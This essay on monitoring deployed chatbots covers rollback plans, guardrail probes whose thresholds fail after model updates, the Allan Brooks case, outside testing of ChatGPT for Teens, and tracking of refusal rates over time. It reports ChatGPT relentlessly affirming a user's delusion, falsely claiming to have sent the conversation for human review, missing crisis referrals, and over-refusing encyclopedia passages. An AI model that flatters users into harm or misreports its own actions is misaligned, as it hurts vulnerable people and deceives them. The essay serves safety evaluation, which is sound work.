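Some failures are so serious that the company should act before it knows how often they happen. One confirmed set of working instructions for a biological weapon should be enough to start an emergency review. In case it needs to return to the old model, the company has to keep that model ready to run, name someone who can restore it at night or over a weekend, and check that it is acceptable.

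A fixed number can be misleading if the traffic changes. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given misbehaviour typically varied more while a model was in service than between one model and the next, partly because OpenAI also changed system prompts. A company can allow for this by keeping a small random group of users on the old model for several weeks and comparing them each day with users of the new model.

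A monitoring system's thresholds can also fail when the model changes. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity instead of its text. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the language model without changing the probe. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

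Developers often test a probe by checking whether harmful prompts still score higher than harmless ones. That test would have missed this problem, because the ranking barely changed in any of the comparisons. An update can raise every prompt's score without changing their ranking, and so push harmless prompts over a fixed threshold.

In an A/B test with such a probe, the worst case would look like a fifteenfold rise in dangerous prompts. The comparison in which flags fell would look like a safety improvement, even though the probe had only become less sensitive.

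The repair takes little work. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the updated model and reset the threshold to flag 1% of them, which restored the false-alarm rate in all nine comparisons in the first phase of their study. The company has to protect the stored set from contamination, because when harmful prompts made up just 1% of it, the reset probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. The company also needs labelled harmful prompts to check whether the probe still catches them. The experiment used public models, and graders that read only text may be less affected, but every update should include a recheck of each monitor at its actual threshold.

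### A warning that reached nobody

In May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, a Canadian businessman with no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a mathematical formula on which the fate of the world depended. The conversation took some 300 hours over about three weeks, according to *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025). Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, later analysed the full transcript with Brooks's permission.

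Adler applied classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT for research by Phang and colleagues. Futurism reports that the classifiers flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks for unwavering agreement and more than 90% for affirming that he was special. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had the means to detect the problem but had not connected the signal to the rest of its safety work.

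This is one case, which Adler examined because it had gone badly. The figures don't show how often the same classifiers would flag a cheerful conversation about a hobby, so OpenAI could not just have intervened at every flag. But even an insensitive rule, such as sending a conversation to a reviewer once 50 of 60 consecutive messages had been flagged, would probably have found this one early.

Brooks also tried to report the problem. ChatGPT generated a false assurance that it had sent the conversation for human review. Adler (2025), *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, describes unhelpful replies from OpenAI's support team. One explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him, and another suggested giving bad responses a thumbs-down. Brooks's detailed account of psychological harm was better evidence than a rating, and a company that invites such reports needs staff who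 can recognise a serious one. In response to Adler's findings, OpenAI said that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how ChatGPT handles distress.

### Checks from outside the company

Outsiders can't see live conversations, but they can repeat the same test after every change. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of settings, prompts, classifiers and features for users aged 13 to 17. It involved no separate model, so a company that ran safety tests only on new models might not have tested it.

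The advocacy group Common Sense Media had already tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts that summer. After the launch, it ran the same prompts on the same kinds of account, for a total of more than 4,000. In October, the group's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, rated the product an "unacceptable risk" in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual role-play, but it failed to refer teenagers to crisis support in more than one in four of the cases where testers thought it should have. It also fell below the institute's 95% standard on three of five severe harms, and some protections had become worse since the launch.

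Alerts to parents also failed. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts without triggering one. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) that the new version did not behave very differently from the old one.

OpenAI disputes the findings. Its objections, as reported by Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, vary in strength:

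- Much of the testing of alerts took place before the parent and teenager accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. This is plausible, because the only accounts that produced alerts had weeks of history. The institute thinks the history itself mattered. Repeating the test on week-old accounts with no sensitive history would help to settle the question.
- Its larger-scale data show that ChatGPT displayed crisis hotlines to under-18s more often during the period. That doesn't answer the criticism, since a chatbot can show more hotlines in total and still miss a quarter of the people who need one.
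- Its system for estimating age uses several signals and can take up to two weeks. It was therefore not meant to switch an adult-registered account as soon as the user claimed to be 13. The institute says its test accounts never switched over many days of testing, but does not specify in its summary whether any ran for the full two weeks.

OpenAI's August update to ChatGPT's everyday model also weakens the before-and-after design, because a change in the results may have come from the model rather than the teenage settings. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies it evaluates, though the funding evidently did not lead to a favourable verdict in this case.

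Regular testing can detect changes that no company has announced. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* describes AI Watchman, a system that prompts chatbots every two weeks to repeat Wikipedia passages on 421 social issues. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, as OpenAI had said it would. But OpenAI had not announced two other changes. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing far more passages about Israel, and early the next month GPT-5 began refusing some about medication abortion. The researchers point to political events at the time but have no evidence of the cause.

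Since the passages are encyclopedia text, AI Watchman mostly measures over-refusal. A model that had started to help with fraud would get the same score as before. The same fortnightly schedule would work with harmful requests, provided testers kept some private so that companies could not train on them. Outsiders can also replay public conversations. Williams and colleagues did this with 100,000 chats from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and their predictions of which of two models would misbehave more in live use were right 64% of the time. OpenAI did much better with its own recent conversations, but anyone with access to the models can run the WildChat test.
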